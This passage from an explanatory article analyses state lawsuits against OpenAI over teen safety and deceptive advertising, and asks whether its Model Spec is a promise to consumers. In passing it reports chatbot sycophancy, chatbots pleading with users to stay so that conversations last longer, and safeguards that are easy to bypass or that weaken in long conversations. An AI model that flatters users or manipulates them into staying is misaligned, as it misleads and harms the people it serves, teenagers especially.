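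The average doesn't rule out serious dependence. If 99 teenagers used ChatGPT for 10 minutes a day and one used it for eight hours, the average would be 14.7 minutes. OpenAI's own research had found that emotional use was concentrated among a small group of people.

OpenAI also introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, so the October allegations may all concern earlier versions. The new product doesn't make earlier advertising true, but it does affect whether a court needs to order new safeguards. Oregon challenges the teen version itself. KLCC's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026) reports the state's allegations that the safeguards are easy to bypass and that parents got no alert when a young user asked about suicide or eating disorders. OpenAI replied that it would keep building safeguards and that it wanted policies for the whole industry, "not just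 one company".

OpenAI's legal defenses are clearer in private lawsuits over a mass shooting at Florida State University. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is not a product and that a chatbot isn't liable when criminals use factual information. The first point could defeat Florida's claims of defective design, but probably not its deceptive-practices claim, because the deceptive-practices law covers services as well as goods. A free speech defense would also be weaker against that claim, because US courts generally don't protect misleading advertising, whatever they decide about a chatbot's replies.

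The only reported ruling in the state cases is procedural. OpenAI moved Florida's lawsuit to federal court in July because one claim refers to a federal law on children's privacy. Florida replied that it was suing only under state law. A federal judge sent the case back to state court, according to *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 14 September 2026).

Two weeks later, Florida asked for a temporary injunction. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) lists the state's requests, which include orders against misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, claiming human attributes it lacks, and letting it prolong conversations to keep users engaged. The last order would cover a chatbot's pleas for users not to leave, which most companion laws don't address. Read broadly, it could also forbid useful follow-up questions.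 The court does not appear to have ruled on the injunction.

The courts may never rule on the main question, because OpenAI could settle. Meta settled child-safety claims by nearly every state for $18 billion in August 2026. Florida may be less willing to settle than most states, since it was one of two that rejected the Meta deal, according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*.

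### Is a behavior specification a promise to consumers?

No court appears to have decided whether the Model Spec's rules count as promises to users. Arguably they do, because OpenAI publishes the document for anyone to read, and a user who finds its rule against flattery could reasonably expect honest criticism of a business plan.

The argument against such a claim starts with OpenAI's caveat that its models fall short of the document, which makes it hard to say that the text misled anyone. A state would also struggle to show that the rule mattered to consumers, most of whom have probably never seen it. And because the rule is a default that users can override, it is hard to read as a guarantee.

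These objections are persuasive when the Model Spec is the only statement at issue, but much weaker when a company advertises its chatbot as safe while knowing that it falls short. A parent who has seen only a LinkedIn post will not have read a caveat in a long technical document. OpenAI had admitted in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken in long conversations, but someone who reads that ChatGPT keeps teenagers "safe by default" would not guess that.

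The Model Spec may therefore be more useful to a state as evidence than as the broken promise itself. Its rule against sycophancy shows that OpenAI considered flattery a fault before the April 2025 update, and OpenAI's own scores show how often its models break its rules. Both could help prove what the company knew when it made broader claims about safety. In its lawsuit against Character.AI, Kentucky similarly contrasted general assurances with actual replies, but it had no behavior specification to draw on.

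### Would liability make companies publish less?

Florida and California have used OpenAI's own disclosures against it. OpenAI warned in a 2023 technical report that GPT-4 might give advice on committing crimes, and Florida cites the warning as proof that the company has known of the danger for years. California similarly cites OpenAI's reports about its agents, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*. A cautious lawyer might advise OpenAI to publish fewer admissions, and to replace a rule such as "don't be sycophantic" with a promise nobody could test, such as "balanced and helpful" replies.

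Vaguer text would also make researchers' work harder. They could score OpenAI's models against its rules only because OpenAI had published those rules, whereas Meta's rules stayed private until a journalist obtained a leaked copy and exposed them.

Publishing less about safety gives a company only limited protection. Florida's law covers omissions as well as false statements, so hiding a known danger can itself be deceptive. A state can also subpoena unpublished internal tests, and once prosecutors have them, a company that kept quiet looks worse than one that warned its users.

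Courts could reduce the pressure further by treating a specification as a statement of goals and holding companies liable only for advertising that contradicts what they know. OpenAI could then keep publishing ambitious rules, as long as it put the important limitations where parents would see them.

Legislators could also require companies to publish their rules on manipulation and the results of testing their chatbots against those rules, much as California already makes operators of companion chatbots publish details of their suicide-prevention protocols. The new requirement would have to specify the level of detail, or companies could comply by publishing generalities. A law could also limit the use of voluntary admissions in court, but that would risk protecting a company that reports a dangerous fault and keeps selling the product unchanged. The protection would have to depend on the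 company warning its users and fixing the fault within a set time.
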